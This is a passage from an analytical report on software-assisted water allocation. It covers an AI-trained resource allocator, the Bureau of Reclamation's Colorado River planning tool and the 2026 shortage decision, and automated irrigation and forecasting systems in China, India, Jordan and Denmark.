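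Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula by setting *w* to (*R*/200)²². With a full pool, *w* is 1 and everybody gets the same. At 190 units it is about 0.32, and at 180 about 0.10, so the rule is almost entirely proportional unless the pool is nearly full. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the learned allocator, and their earnings were more equal.

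A retrained allocator later earned somewhat more than the formula, but with more inequality. Players clearly preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained the simple rules to players in the second experiment, so some of this preference may come from the explanation. For a canal, the preference would still be a reason to use software to find a good rule and then let people read, discuss and apply it without the software.

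The game differs greatly from sharing a canal. Players had no upstream or downstream positions, could not talk or vote, and risked only a bonus payment. They came from Britain and the United States. Irrigation water does not grow when a farmer returns it, so the closest equivalent to giving back in the game is probably labour or fees that maintain the canal.

The learned policy could even do harm if an operator copied it directly. In the game, a low pool meant that players had returned too little, so strictness made sense. A reservoir may be low because it has not rained, and the same rule would then punish farmers hardest during a drought they had not caused. A few weeks without water can also kill a crop, which is a more serious loss than the earnings a player missed by going a few rounds without units.

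*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) is closer to real systems because it models each participant as a local pool connected to others. A network can represent how some people depend on particular neighbours, which the four-player game leaves out.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe another experiment, in which some players started each round with 10 coins and others with as few as 2. An allocator trained to win players' votes rewarded contributions relative to what each person had. Under this rule, a household that gave two of its four spare days to canal repairs would count the same as one that gave five of its ten. The rule beat the researchers' alternatives in majority votes, but Tacchetti and colleagues point out that a majority can override a legitimate minority. They also report that developers in this field do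 not consider such systems ready for real social policy.

### Who chooses the objectives

Engineers have the best claim to decide how to measure an objective, because a poorly defined one can be impossible to compute or easy to satisfy by accident. Governments have a better claim to decide which objectives count, because they can represent the whole basin, including towns that no farmers' association speaks for, and voters or courts can hold them to account. The argument for users is that they live with the results and may know which objectives are missing. Farmers in Bali, for example, could have told planners that their objectives omitted pests.

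A sensible division of work would have users and public authorities set the objectives and minimums, and engineers compute what is possible. The timing of consultation also matters. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of decision-support methods, distinguishes methods that use people's preferences after the software has found the plans from interactive methods, in which people respond during the search. If people are asked only before the search, they must state trade-offs without knowing how much of one objective they would give up to gain more of another.

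No village meeting can compare 327 plans, so somebody has to make a shortlist, and whoever does so influences the choice, as with drawing up a ballot. The group could reduce that influence by setting the rule for the shortlist itself, for example the best plan for each branch canal plus three compromises. The Colorado River planning tool is a large-scale attempt to let the parties explore plans themselves. Even a complete set of efficient plans cannot make the parties agree, and the Nile governments represented in Osika and colleagues' model remain deadlocked.

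### Heads, land or water rights

On a canal shared by ten households, one might own 55 hectares and the other nine 5 hectares each. Dividing 100 hours of water equally among households gives each 10 hours, while dividing it by land gives the large owner 55 hours and the others 5 each. If votes are also weighted by land, the large owner outvotes the other nine combined, and a land-weighted median of the households' answers would be that owner's answer.

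The argument for counting people is that everyone needs to eat and drink, and a person's needs do not grow with the size of their farm. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) measures equity in water distribution per person, not per village, so a village of 250 counts ten times as much as one of 25. It assumes that everyone in a village has equal access to its water, which is not true where wells are locked, as in Bangladesh.

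There is a practical case for weighting interests by land owned, since crops need water by the hectare and dividing it equally among farmers would leave some fields dry and flood others. This is also fair in one respect if owners contribute labour and fees in proportion to their land. But it gives no say to tenants, or to women whose names are not on the title.

Legal rights protect people who relied on them. A farmer who paid more for land with a secure water right, and borrowed to plant trees on it, has a serious complaint if software changes the allocation. Rights also make allocations predictable. But old rights reflect who had power when they were written down, and people who have used water for generations without papers may have no legal right to it.

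An association can use these principles for different decisions. Counting people seems right for drinking water and basic subsistence, while land or rights can guide how the rest of the irrigation water is shared. To change the rules, the association could require approval from both a majority of members and the owners of a majority of the land. That would stop the large owner from dictating to nine neighbours, though it would also let that owner block changes they want. The software can apply any of these principles, but switching between them in its settings would amount to redistributing property.

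### People and rivers missing from the data

Some of the people affected, most clearly downstream users, have no meeting to attend. *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (2026) sets out a range of rules for sharing water among countries along a river. At one extreme, each country keeps all the water that enters the river on its territory, and at the other, all the water passes to the last country. Under the rules in between, each country keeps a fixed share of the water available to it and passes on the rest.

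In an example with three countries along a river, the local inflows are 60, 30 and 10 units, listed from upstream to downstream. If each country except the last keeps half the water available to it, the first keeps 30 units and passes on 30. The second then has 60 and keeps 30, and the last gets 40. Another rule splits each inflow equally among the country where it arises and all those downstream, which gives the three countries 20, 35 and 45 units.

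Upstream countries can argue that a river's water arises on their land, and downstream countries can argue that the river does not belong to whoever it reaches first. The downstream argument is stronger on a canal, because all the water enters at the intake. If each farmer kept the water that enters along their own stretch, the farmers nearest the intake would get all of it.

Farmers can also drop out of the data while they still have land on the canal. Many models score supply as water delivered divided by demand, with a maximum of 1. If farmers need 100 units and receive 80, the score is 0.8. Suppose the farmers at the end of the canal who went without water then give up irrigating, and the operator estimates demand from recent orders. Estimated demand falls to 80 and the score rises to 1, although no one has received any more water. An operator could avoid this by estimating demand from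 all the land the canal was built to serve.

An optimising system can treat an ecosystem's needs as an objective or as a limit. The argument for a limit is that fish cannot be compensated for losses, and a good year does not bring back a population that died in a bad one. The argument for an objective is that a minimum flow tends to become the normal flow, while an objective makes the software optimise for conditions better than the minimum. The Lake Como study used both a minimum flow and an objective that counted the days when releases stayed within the river's natural range, because flows that are too high also do damage.

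How an objective is calculated matters as much as which objectives are chosen. *MARLIN*'s ecology objective adds up the outflow from all the reservoirs and compares the total with what the environment needs, so a large release into one river could make up for a dry bed in another. Setting a separate minimum for each stretch of river would prevent this. Showing the formula to a fisherman or an ecologist before switching the system on might also prevent it.

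## The Colorado River planning tool and its outcome

In November 2023, the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the big dams on the Colorado River, put its planning model for the river on a public website. Anyone could register, write operating rules for the two main reservoirs and see what those rules would do over 30 years. The site included some examples from an algorithm that had searched for good rules. By August 2026, the seven states that share the river still had not agreed on new rules, so the federal government issued its own, and Nevada sued.

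### Why the old rules were running out

Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, releases water to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin and lie mostly above Powell. Arizona, California and Nevada form the Lower Basin and depend on what Powell releases. Thirty tribes and Mexico also have a stake in the river. The Interior Department (2026), the bureau's parent agency, says 40 million people and millions of acres of farmland and ranchland depend on the river. Conservation groups care how the dams release water because the releases affect fish and habitat downstream.

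Under rules from 2007, deliveries to the Lower Basin fell in steps as Mead fell. The delivery figures in Smith and Bonham (2025), *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool*, imply these cuts, in acre-feet a year:

| Level of Lake Mead | Arizona | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 320,000 | 13,000 | 0 |
| 1,025 to 1,050 feet | 400,000 | 17,000 | 0 |
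| Below 1,025 feet | 480,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

Arizona bore about 96 per cent of each cut. These rules, the 2019 drought plans that supplemented them, and related agreements with Mexico all expire at the end of 2026.

The 2007 rules had not stopped the reservoirs from shrinking. The period from 2000 to 2022 was one of the driest 23-year periods in a 1,200-year record, according to *Applying DMDU to the Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* (Zeff, Smith and colleagues, 2023). Lake Powell and Lake Mead were each about 35 per cent full in early 2025, and by August 2026 they held less water between them than at any time since Powell began to fill in 1963. The rules may have contributed to the decline along with drought. The Colorado River District (2026), which represents water users in the Upper Basin, told the Bureau of Reclamation that operations under the rules had kept the system out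 of balance.

### Writing a rule for two lakes

The web tool let people draw up their own plans using only a browser, whereas agencies usually draw up a plan and then ask for comments. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* page offers help to anyone who finds the tool overwhelming. If the tool could not build the plan a user had in mind, bureau staff would recreate it or model it separately.

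A user first chooses one of six ways to release water from Lake Powell and one of eight ways to cut Lower Basin deliveries, which gives 48 combinations. The bureau later added a seventh release option, bringing the total to 56. The user then sets the lake levels and water volumes. For example, a strategy might release 8 million acre-feet a year from Powell when the lake is above 3,570 feet and 7 million when it is lower. It might also cut Lower Basin deliveries by a million acre-feet whenever Lake Mead is below 1,050 feet, and by another half million if the river's average flow over the past three years has been very low. The user can also choose to send water to the river's delta every one to five years.

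The strategy then goes to the Colorado River Simulation System, the model the Bureau of Reclamation uses for long-term planning. States, tribes, cities and consultants had worked with this model in a joint group since 2010, so many of them already accepted it. *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6* (2023), one of the bureau's public training sessions, explains that the model tests every strategy in 8,400 futures, which combine three starting reservoir levels, seven levels of Upper Basin demand and 400 river flow sequences.

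Of the 400 flow sequences, 33 replay the years 1988 to 2020 from different starting points, and 64 come from climate models. Another 50 reshuffle the years of a severe sixteenth-century drought. The remaining 253 use wet and dry patterns from the distant past, with flows taken from the historical record or climate models. For part of this set, the bureau used machine learning to group thousands of candidate sequences by their pattern, then sampled across the groups to include every kind of future.

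### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners used to estimate how likely a bad outcome was by running the model over one set of flow sequences and reporting, for example, that Powell fell too low in 12 per cent of them. That figure depends on the set. If a plan fails in 40 per cent of dry futures and 5 per cent of wet ones, its risk is 12 per cent when a fifth of the futures are dry and 33 per cent when four-fifths are. Climate scientists do not agree on which set is right, a situation specialists call deep uncertainty. The method the bureau chose, decision-making under deep uncertainty, is a search for plans that do acceptably well across a very wide range of futures.

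The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) defines a plan's *robustness* as the percentage of futures in which it meets a goal. Each goal specifies a quantity, a threshold, a direction and a frequency. For example, a goal might be for Lake Powell's level to stay above 3,500 feet in 100 per cent of months, which leaves a 10-foot margin above the dam's minimum level for generating power, 3,490 feet. A plan that meets this goal in 6,300 of the 8,400 futures has a robustness of 75 per cent. For other goals, a user may decide that a short dip does no harm and set the frequency at, say, 95 per cent of months. More than 100 measures are available, so a fisheries biologist and a city's water manager can score the same plan on different ones.

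*Vulnerability* describes the conditions under which a plan fails. The bureau used a machine-learning method to find these conditions for the draft plans it published in 2026. The method takes one measure of river flow, such as the average over the driest ten years, tries each value as a threshold, and keeps the one above which about nine in ten futures meet the goal. One draft plan, called Supply Driven, was likely to let Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year through a ten-year drought. The river averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021. Anyone can weigh this result without trusting a forecast, because a repeat of those years would probably be enough to make the plan fail.

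Robustness scores need more care than the bureau's account suggests, because they count every future equally, which has much the same effect as assigning equal probabilities. Suppose plan A meets a goal in 90 per cent of wet futures and 20 per cent of dry ones, and plan B in 70 and 45 per cent. If half the futures are dry, B ranks first by 57.5 per cent to 55, but if only 30 per cent are dry, A ranks first by 69 to 62.5. The bureau deliberately included droughts worse than any on record, which guards against complacency but favours plans that cut deliveries early. A farmer who would bear those cuts could reasonably ask how the bureau chose the futures.

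### What the search algorithm contributed

An empty website would have been hard to use, so the bureau filled it with strategies found by Borg, an evolutionary search algorithm similar to the one that did best on the Nile. Like that algorithm, Borg keeps only the Pareto-efficient strategies, as Zagona and Lynn (2025) explain in *Borg-RiverWare*. Borg simulated about 250,000 strategies from ten of the combinations, and the bureau loaded about 200 of them. The bureau told users that these strategies were for learning only and did not represent its preferences.

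The 200 strategies also helped people test ideas without drawing attention. An Arizona negotiator might want to see what a very large cut would do for Lake Mead without anyone mistaking the test for an offer. The site hides who made a strategy, and whether a person or an algorithm made it. If it had opened with no strategies, people would have tried to guess where the first few came from. Those strategies were much less conspicuous among 200 others.

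Borg's results also suggested that there was little room for a clever solution. In the bureau's preliminary comparison, all ten combinations covered similar ranges of performance and had the same two main trade-offs, one between stored water and deliveries and the other between Powell's level and Mead's. Changing the form of the rule could move a loss from one lake to the other or from this year to a later one, but it could not avoid the loss, because water kept in a reservoir is not delivered to users downstream.

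Researchers had neglected the question of whether people find such results useful. No earlier study had formally asked practitioners what they thought of the trade-offs when Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling (2019) took this kind of search to them in *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*.

### Who would lose the water

The tool did not divide shortages among states or users. It modelled every cut as one total for the Lower Basin.

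The website treats a cut of a million acre-feet as the same strategy, with the same scores, however Arizona, California and Nevada divide it. If the states shared the cut in proportion to their normal allocations (2.8 million acre-feet for Arizona, 4.4 million for California and 0.3 million for Nevada), Arizona would lose about 373,000 acre-feet, California 587,000 and Nevada 40,000. If they shared it in the same proportions as the 2007 cuts, Arizona would lose 960,000, Nevada 40,000 and California nothing.

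The tool treated Upper Basin water use as one of the uncertain inputs, like the weather, so users could not cut it. Yet whether the upstream states should take cuts was a central dispute. California's lead negotiator, JB Hamby, argued that they should, as Snider (2026) reports in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*. The tool also left out other reservoirs and voluntary conservation, and a separate process covered deliveries to Mexico.

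The bureau described the site as a screening tool and said that later stages would deal with these details. Parties may explore more freely when no screen shows their own name beside a loss, and a simpler tool is easier to learn. But for most of the people affected, the decision that mattered was how to divide the shortage. A canal operator who built a small version for farmers would have the same problem if it showed only the total water saved. It would probably need to show how many hours of water each branch canal would lose, though nobody has tested this.

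### Who used it

By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies, so many visitors presumably only browsed. The bureau also ran six education sessions and two training sessions, open to tribes, states, irrigation districts, cities, charities and Mexico.

Smith and Bonham, who presented the tool to other modellers, report that conservation groups, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used it to prepare formal input. Seven conservation organisations sent the Bureau of Reclamation a joint proposal in March 2024, and the two federal agencies sent theirs a month later. According to the bureau, the tool played "a major role" in shaping the releases and shortages in the draft plan Maximum Operational Flexibility. It also helped the two agencies set the performance goals behind Powell's operation in another draft plan, Enhanced Coordination.

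The tool did affect the options, and some of that influence went to groups with less negotiating power than the states. But this account comes from the bureau, which built the tool. About everyone else, the bureau writes only that "it is assumed that many others gained valuable knowledge". No independent evaluation appears to exist. The anonymous logins that protected negotiators also make one harder, because even the bureau cannot tell from the records how much the states' negotiators used the site, if at all.

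The planning tool seems to have had limited influence on the states' proposals. The four Upper Basin states submitted a plan on 5 March 2024, four months after the tool's launch, and the three Lower Basin states submitted a different one the next day. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Alternatives Development* page lists both plans, along with later submissions from Phoenix, the Gila River Indian Community and a group of 20 tribes. The bureau then held more than 60 meetings to refine the proposals and look for overlap.

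Control over the goals also narrowed as the process went on. On the website, each user decided what counted as acceptable performance. For the official draft, the bureau decided this with federal scientists, cooperating agencies and consulting firms, in three to six meetings for each of 17 subjects such as fish or electricity. Specialists probably set better thresholds for fish than a casual user would, but it is less obvious who counts as a specialist on water shortages.

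### From the draft to the decision

The bureau published its draft environmental impact statement, the legally required comparison of plans, on 9 January 2026. It received 18,127 submissions by 2 March, according to its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* page, but only 785 were unique and most of the rest were form letters.

The states remained deadlocked. In June, during the river's worst water year on record, the bureau announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states did not agree, as Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*. By then, Arizona, California and Nevada had proposed two years of specific cuts among themselves, some conditional on federal money. Parts of the proposal annoyed the upstream states. CalMatters' *Band-Aid, not a cure* (2026) concluded that no state, water agency or federal official had shown the power or the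 will to break the deadlock.

The final statement came out on 31 July and the decision on 21 August. Neither contains a long-term formula for sharing shortages. The decision sets a framework through 2036, under which the Interior Department will issue operating plans every two years unless the states agree on something else. Snider describes this as breaking the fight into smaller chunks without resolving any of the fundamental disputes.

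The first two-year plan cuts Arizona's water by 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27 per cent of its supply and 48 per cent more than its previous cut, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet under the decision, according to Heath's *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (2026).

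Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, had already called the options in the July statement unacceptable because they could force her state to take most of the cuts. Phoenix's mayor, Kate Gallego, said the city was ready to use less water but called Arizona's share of the burden wrong. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum thanked the states, the 30 tribes and Mexico for their feedback, and his department said the plan drew on proposals from both basins and from tribes.

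### The tribes' objections

Several tribes described that feedback very differently. In *Colorado River tribes say feds left them out of final shortage talks*, Krol (2026) reported that the Colorado River Indian Tribes, who hold Arizona's largest and most senior water right, said federal officials had left them out of the final discussions. In *Tribes push back on federal plan for Colorado River water cuts*, published on the day of the decision, Herrera Carbajal (2026) reported complaints that tribes had not been properly considered and that the plan did not reflect their rights.

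Tribes had the same access to the website as everyone else, and the bureau had invited them to its training, but they objected to a different stage of the process. The tool counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, however good the software is, because people who design a strategy have no say in whether anyone adopts it. Consent law determines what the government owed the tribes beyond consultation.

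The tribes' interests also differ from one another, and not every tribe falls within a single basin. The Navajo Nation's land extends into both, as Bitsóí (2026) describes in *What the new rules for a shrinking Colorado River mean*. Some rights remain unsettled, and a model can't simulate deliveries to a tribe until someone has decided how much water the tribe may take. Tribes have negotiated a settlement of the largest outstanding claim to the river, with billions of dollars for water infrastructure, but four states are holding it up, according to Hager and Olalde (2026) in *Native American tribes came together to secure their rights*.

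### In court and still negotiating

Nevada sued on 24 August, three days after the decision. Law360's *Nevada Challenges Feds' Plan For Colorado River Shortages* reports that the state asked a federal judge to block the framework, arguing that a flawed review and analysis threatened to put the shortages on the three Lower Basin states. Arizona's water department asked to join the case on 16 October, and the Central Arizona Project, which supplies the state's most populated areas, followed later that month. The project's general manager said the government had disregarded the Colorado River Compact, the century-old agreement among the states, according to *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit* (Edwards, 2026). On 6 November, Arizona officials confirmed that the government had asked for more time to respond.

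The same parties kept negotiating, and by early December Arizona, California and Nevada had sent the federal government a draft agreement that divided the cutbacks among them. The Central Arizona Project hopes the agreement will give certainty through 2028. But California's large farm and city water agencies disagreed about California's share of the cutbacks, according to *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (Hager, 2026).

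### Two readings of the case

On the more favourable reading, the tool succeeded as a planning tool. It gave outsiders access to the government's own model, helped to shape two of the draft plans, and made the trade-offs hard to deny. Without it, conservation groups would have had to hire modellers or limit themselves to commenting on other people's plans. The states' deadlock does not show that the tool failed, because the bureau never promised that it would produce an agreement between the states.

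On a sceptical reading, the parties had enough information but disagreed about who had a right to the water and who should lose it, and better information about reservoir levels would not change what each side wants. The public complaints fit this reading fairly well, since most concern the division of cuts or the meaning of the compact. Nevada's suit is a partial exception because it also challenges the analysis.

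Incentives may explain more than either. In the Bangladeshi villages, a failure to agree left everyone without a well. On the Colorado, it left the decision to the Interior Department, and under the existing legal order Arizona would take cuts first. The upstream states therefore had less to fear from deadlock, although they could still lose a lawsuit over the compact. This would explain why the three downstream states agreed on cuts among themselves while the two basins did not reach a deal. The talks were private, so this explanation is inferred from the positions the states took.

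On present evidence, the favourable reading seems right about the range of options, and the sceptical reading seems right about the outcome. It is less clear whether modelling failed to settle the dispute or the tool left out the part of the dispute that needed modelling. Negotiators agreed on the 2007 rules after exploring hundreds of scenarios without a public website, but they had more water to share, so that case doesn't help much in deciding between the two explanations.

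Researchers could start by interviewing negotiators. If negotiators could name ideas they had dropped after seeing where those ideas failed, the tool changed minds even though it did not produce a deal. Researchers could also compare each party's position before November 2023 with its later proposals, and invite people to disclose how much they had used the site.

Researchers could go further with an experiment that gives some mock negotiating teams no tool, some the original tool, and some a version that divides cuts by state and includes the Upper Basin. If teams with the fuller version reached more agreements, the omission was a mistake. If they reached fewer because each team could see exactly what it stood to lose, the bureau was right to leave out the division by state.

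## Automated irrigation and farm advice in use

The Colorado River tool let people compare plans before anyone acted on them. Other software already moves canal gates and advises farmers when to sow or water. Reports on these systems usually give the number of users or their satisfaction, which doesn't show whether farmers have a say. Suppose an irrigation agency offers a scheduling app to 100 farmers. Eighty use it, 60 of those say they are satisfied, and ten report that the schedule doesn't suit their soil. If the agency changes nothing in response, the farmers have had no influence, even though adoption is 80 per cent and satisfaction among users is 75 per cent.

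Influence over a system also differs from control over one's own field. A farmer can avoid the effects of a bad forecast by ignoring it, but this does not improve the forecast for anyone else. Farmers on a shared canal cannot opt out in this way, because a closed gate affects them whether or not they agree with the decision to close it.

| System | What the software does | What farmers can do | What the evidence measures |
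|---|---|---|---|
| Canals in Ningxia, China | Works out gate settings and moves gates | Ask the village water manager | Water use and staff time |
| Monsoon forecasts, India | Estimates when local rains will start | Ignore the forecast | Reach and accuracy |
| A start-up's weather stations | Predicts weather for small areas | Choose station sites, advise the company | Some influence, on the company's own account |
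| Sensors on farms in Jordan | Measures soil and weather, controls some irrigation | Decide how much to water | Adoption and use |
| Solar pumps in Gujarat, India | Shows each farmer's output | Report faults, compare with neighbours | Use, and some satisfaction |
| Groundwater model, north-west China | Predicts water levels in wells | On paper, complain and advise on ecology | Accuracy |

### Ningxia's gates and water budgets

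The Qingtongxia district in Ningxia irrigates about 337,000 hectares and began a three-year, 7.4-billion-yuan modernisation in March 2025. 赵 (2026), in *智能技术赋能古老灌区*, a Chinese version of the People's Daily report, describes software that plans water releases as well as carrying out the mouse click in Qin's account. Staff enter weather and other data, and a model works out the best gate settings hour by hour. In a trial run, it got water to nearly 670 hectares of maize when the crop needed it. A regional water official said that experienced staff used to judge when to release water, but now the model runs and the gates move by themselves. He did not explain what makes one plan better than another, or who decided that.

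Farmers come into the process through a water budget, which 张 (2026) describes in *精打细算，像管钱一样管水*, another People's Daily article. Each December and January, village water managers list how much water each household will need in the coming year. A cooperative passes the lists to the local water bureau, which sends them to the regional water department, and the regional government approves the totals. The budget starts at the village level, but the managers fill in each household's figure from a standard that experts have set for each crop.

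Little information beyond the area and the crop is passed upwards. If the standard for maize were 400 cubic metres per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare), a household with ten mu would get 4,000 cubic metres whether its soil was sandy or heavy.

The article opens with Zhao Shengxin, a farmer in Shamiao village, wondering whether his maize would grow better with more water. The village water manager told him to stop wondering because experts had calculated the right amount for his field. The article presents this as reassurance, and the manager may well have been right. In one township, irrigation of maize fell from nearly 1,000 cubic metres per mu to 400 under the budgets, while yields rose in some areas. Farmers in Mozambique also gave young crops too much water. But the article doesn't describe anyone checking Zhao's field or passing on his question, so he was informed without being consulted.

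A budget holder that needs more water can apply to the water bureau for permission to buy from a holder with water to spare. In farming, only users above a certain size hold their own budgets, so a household with ten mu presumably depends on its cooperative to apply. One chemical plant paid 40,000 yuan for almost 20,000 cubic metres, or about 2 yuan per cubic metre. Hayek's argument depends on price signals of this kind, which most canals lack. The signal is still weak, since trades in 2025 came to about 1 per cent of the region's water budget.

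Officials expect Qingtongxia's current modernisation project to save another 54 million cubic metres of water a year, which is under 2 per cent of what the district now takes from the Yellow River. Much of that saving will come from concrete works rather than software. The district's annual withdrawals have fallen from 6.64 to 3.21 billion cubic metres, but the decline dates back to works that began in 1998, so it should not all be attributed to the current project.

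All of this comes from state media, which quote officials, contractors and satisfied farmers. An independent auditor would want delivery records for individual farms from before and after automation. Ningxia's irrigation districts now have 473,000 digital water meters, so the records from after automation may already exist. If they were published with a breakdown by branch canal, they would show whether farms at the tail end get their share of the water.

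### When nobody needs your shovel

*这座大坝“管”住黄河 下游“淌”出甜日子* (唐, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, includes the recollections of Wei Runhua, a 65-year-old villager in Qingtongxia. He remembers when every household shoveled silt from the earth canals each spring and autumn. He also recalls constant quarrels over water in the 1980s and 1990s, and waits of a day or two for a turn.

Like Nepal's permanent headworks, smooth concrete channels that collect less silt and gates that one operator can adjust could take away the bargaining power that tail-end farmers got from maintenance work. This inference is fairly weak. Wei did the work and still went short of water, so it cannot have given him much bargaining power. Dredging boats and concrete also seem to have replaced most of the digging, whether or not smart gates were installed. Wei now says that the water keeps up with his grapes,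 and a reliable supply may matter more to him than a bargaining position that never got him enough water.

Automated metering can also limit the discretion of local staff. In another part of Ningxia, a water manager named Ma Yuanhao used to judge the flow through earth gates by eye, with large errors. Now he watches the volume on his phone and shuts a gate two kilometres away when it reaches the set amount. When nobody could measure the flow exactly, a manager could give an extra quarter of an hour of water to a struggling field, or to a relative. Exact metering makes both harder, so it probably protects farmers who lack connections but leaves them without the one official who could bend a rule for them.

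An irrigation district could keep some of that flexibility openly by letting its manager allocate a small share of the water at his discretion and requiring him to publish who got it. The published list would matter as much as the water. Shamiao has about 4,000 mu of maize, which would need 1.6 million cubic metres at 400 per mu. With 2 per cent of that, the manager could give a tenth more water to 800 mu. Nobody appears to have tried this in Ningxia.

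### A forecast for 38 million farmers

A forecast doesn't reduce anyone's water supply, and the farmer still decides what to do. Much of India's farming depends on a single rainy season of about four months, and a farmer who sows after a false start to the rains can lose the seed. Most public forecasts of the monsoon's arrival have covered only Kerala, at the country's southern tip, so they are little help to a farmer a thousand kilometres away.

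*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested how well six AI weather models predicted the local start of the rains. The results helped to select models for a project led by India's agriculture ministry. In 2025, the project blended two of the models into local forecasts for 38 million farmers. The forecasts gave probabilities rather than a single date.

Probabilities let farmers use knowledge that they have never told anyone. Suppose a farmer can sow now or wait two weeks. Waiting brings a harvest worth 7. Sowing now brings 10 if the rains continue, but the farmer ends up 2 out of pocket if they stop. With *p* as the chance that they continue, sowing now is better on average when

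10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 7,

which means when *p* is above 75 per cent. A neighbour with a well could rescue the seedlings and still get 6 if the rains stopped, so for her the threshold is only 25 per cent. If the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance, the first farmer should wait and the neighbour should sow. A message that simply advised everyone to sow would be wrong for one of them, and the ministry would need to know about every well in the village to do better.

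The forecasts help only if farmers understand and trust the probabilities. The programme reached 38 million farmers, and the benchmark measures accuracy against recorded rain, but neither shows how many farmers read the message, changed their sowing date or harvested more. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* cites earlier evidence that farmers can benefit from forecasts of local onset issued weeks ahead, so a benefit is plausible. Even a weak response would matter at this scale, since one percent of 38 million farmers is 380,000 people.

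A survey could compare sowing dates in places that received the forecasts with those in similar places that did not, rather than ask farmers whether they liked the forecasts. If the ministry chose at random which places got the messages first, the comparison would be close to an experiment.

Farmers could also influence the forecast by helping to define how much rain, over how many days, counts as the start of the season. The best definition may differ between clay and sandy soils. Outsiders are in a fairly good position to test other definitions. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), which grew out of work with the ministry, reports that Google and a European forecasting centre had made the AI models public and that India's weather service had published 125 years of rain-gauge data. A state university could use these to check a definition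 that local farmers proposed.

### A farmer on the advisory board

The start-up in the study by Elmqvist and colleagues went further in asking farmers about design. It sells local weather predictions based partly on readings from stations in farmers' fields. It held workshops on early versions of the station and the app, and gave a local farmer a seat on its advisory board.

The clearest result was a change to the company's rain maps. Its model produces probabilities, so the maps looked blurred, while the radar images that farmers are used to have sharp edges. The blurred maps were more accurate, but the company feared that users would think they were worse, so it redesigned them as a compromise between the two styles. If there is a 40 per cent chance of rain over a whole farm, a sharp map might show the northern fields wet and the southern ones dry, and a farmer might spray the southern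 fields, wrongly confident that they will stay dry. Feedback can therefore make a forecast more popular but slightly more misleading. The study does not report whether farmers made better decisions with the new maps.

Farmers also choose where to put the stations, which affects where the predictions are most detailed. Some now send rented combine harvesters to whichever field has the best conditions, instead of planning the route in advance from public forecasts. Farmers therefore control part of the system, but they had no part in designing the model.

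The company owns the stations and their data. Farmers accept this in return for better predictions, because they worry that publishing details of their fields could affect prices and help competitors. Larger farms gain most, because they can afford staff to work with data. The start-up has also found customers outside farming, such as racing teams, who want a forecast for every minute of the next three hours, while farmers look 8 to 12 hours ahead. If those customers came to pay more, one farmer on an advisory board could do little to keep the company focused on harvests.

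The case offers more specific evidence of influence than most because it identifies a design that changed. But three of the study's authors work at the Aarhus company Cordulus, and the paper credits the forecasting model to research led by one of them. The remark it quotes about blurred maps is also someone's idea of what a user might say, not a farmer's complaint. Interviews with farmers who had cancelled their subscriptions would be a useful check.

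### Weather stations without crop figures

*Exploring technology adoption and integration into irrigation decisions amongst farmers* (Egbebiyi, 2026) reports on visits and interviews at 45 farms in Jordan. Grants had paid for most of the farms' technology. Weather stations were in place at 51 per cent of the farms, but only two farms (4.4 per cent) had worked out the figures needed to turn readings into a watering schedule.

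One of these figures is the crop coefficient, which converts the drying power of the weather into the needs of a particular crop at a particular stage. The calculation is

daily water need = crop coefficient × reference evaporation.

If the weather station gives a reference evaporation of 6 millimetres a day, a seedling with a crop coefficient of 0.4 needs 2.4 millimetres a day and a full-grown plant with a coefficient of 1.15 needs 6.9. Field capacity, the amount of water a soil holds once the excess has drained away, helps determine how long the crop can go between waterings. If the roots can use 40 millimetres before the plant suffers, the full-grown crop needs water every five or six days. On a sandy soil where the roots can use only 15 millimetres, it needs water every two days.

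The other farmers relied on experience and trial and error, such as watering slightly more in hotter weather. In the example above, the plant's water need nearly triples as it grows, so a small adjustment for temperature would miss most of the change. But many farmers also watch their plants, and the 4.4 per cent refers to scheduling figures, not harvests, so it doesn't prove that the rest watered badly.

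National soil and farm services had not helped farmers find these figures. Egbebiyi blames this on a view of smart irrigation that focuses on buying hardware. Weather stations were mainly on farms with grants, while farmers who spent their own money preferred soil-moisture sensors and irrigation controls. Perhaps donors chose equipment that was easy to fund, while farmers wanted equipment they could use right away. Farmers with grants may also have run different kinds of farm from those without. A donor could test these explanations by letting farmers spend the same grant on any device they wanted, or on a soil test.

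The study measures adoption and use, not whether farmers influenced the grant programmes, although the pattern of purchases suggests that asking farmers might have changed what was bought.

### Finding faults by WhatsApp

Farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat built their own feedback channel because the official one was incomplete. They run irrigation pumps on solar power and sell the surplus to the grid under a 25-year state scheme launched in 2018. In *Insights from Farmer-Managed Decentralized Solar Irrigation Systems*, Choudhury, Rathod and Yadav (2026) spent more than two years following eleven farmers in the scheme and nine in the pilot project that inspired it.

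The scheme's app shows each farmer how much power their own panels have generated, but not anyone else's output. It is ordinary monitoring software, not AI. Farmers valued it because their pumps are often far from home, and they could report faults through it, though one said the service staff were sometimes unavailable.

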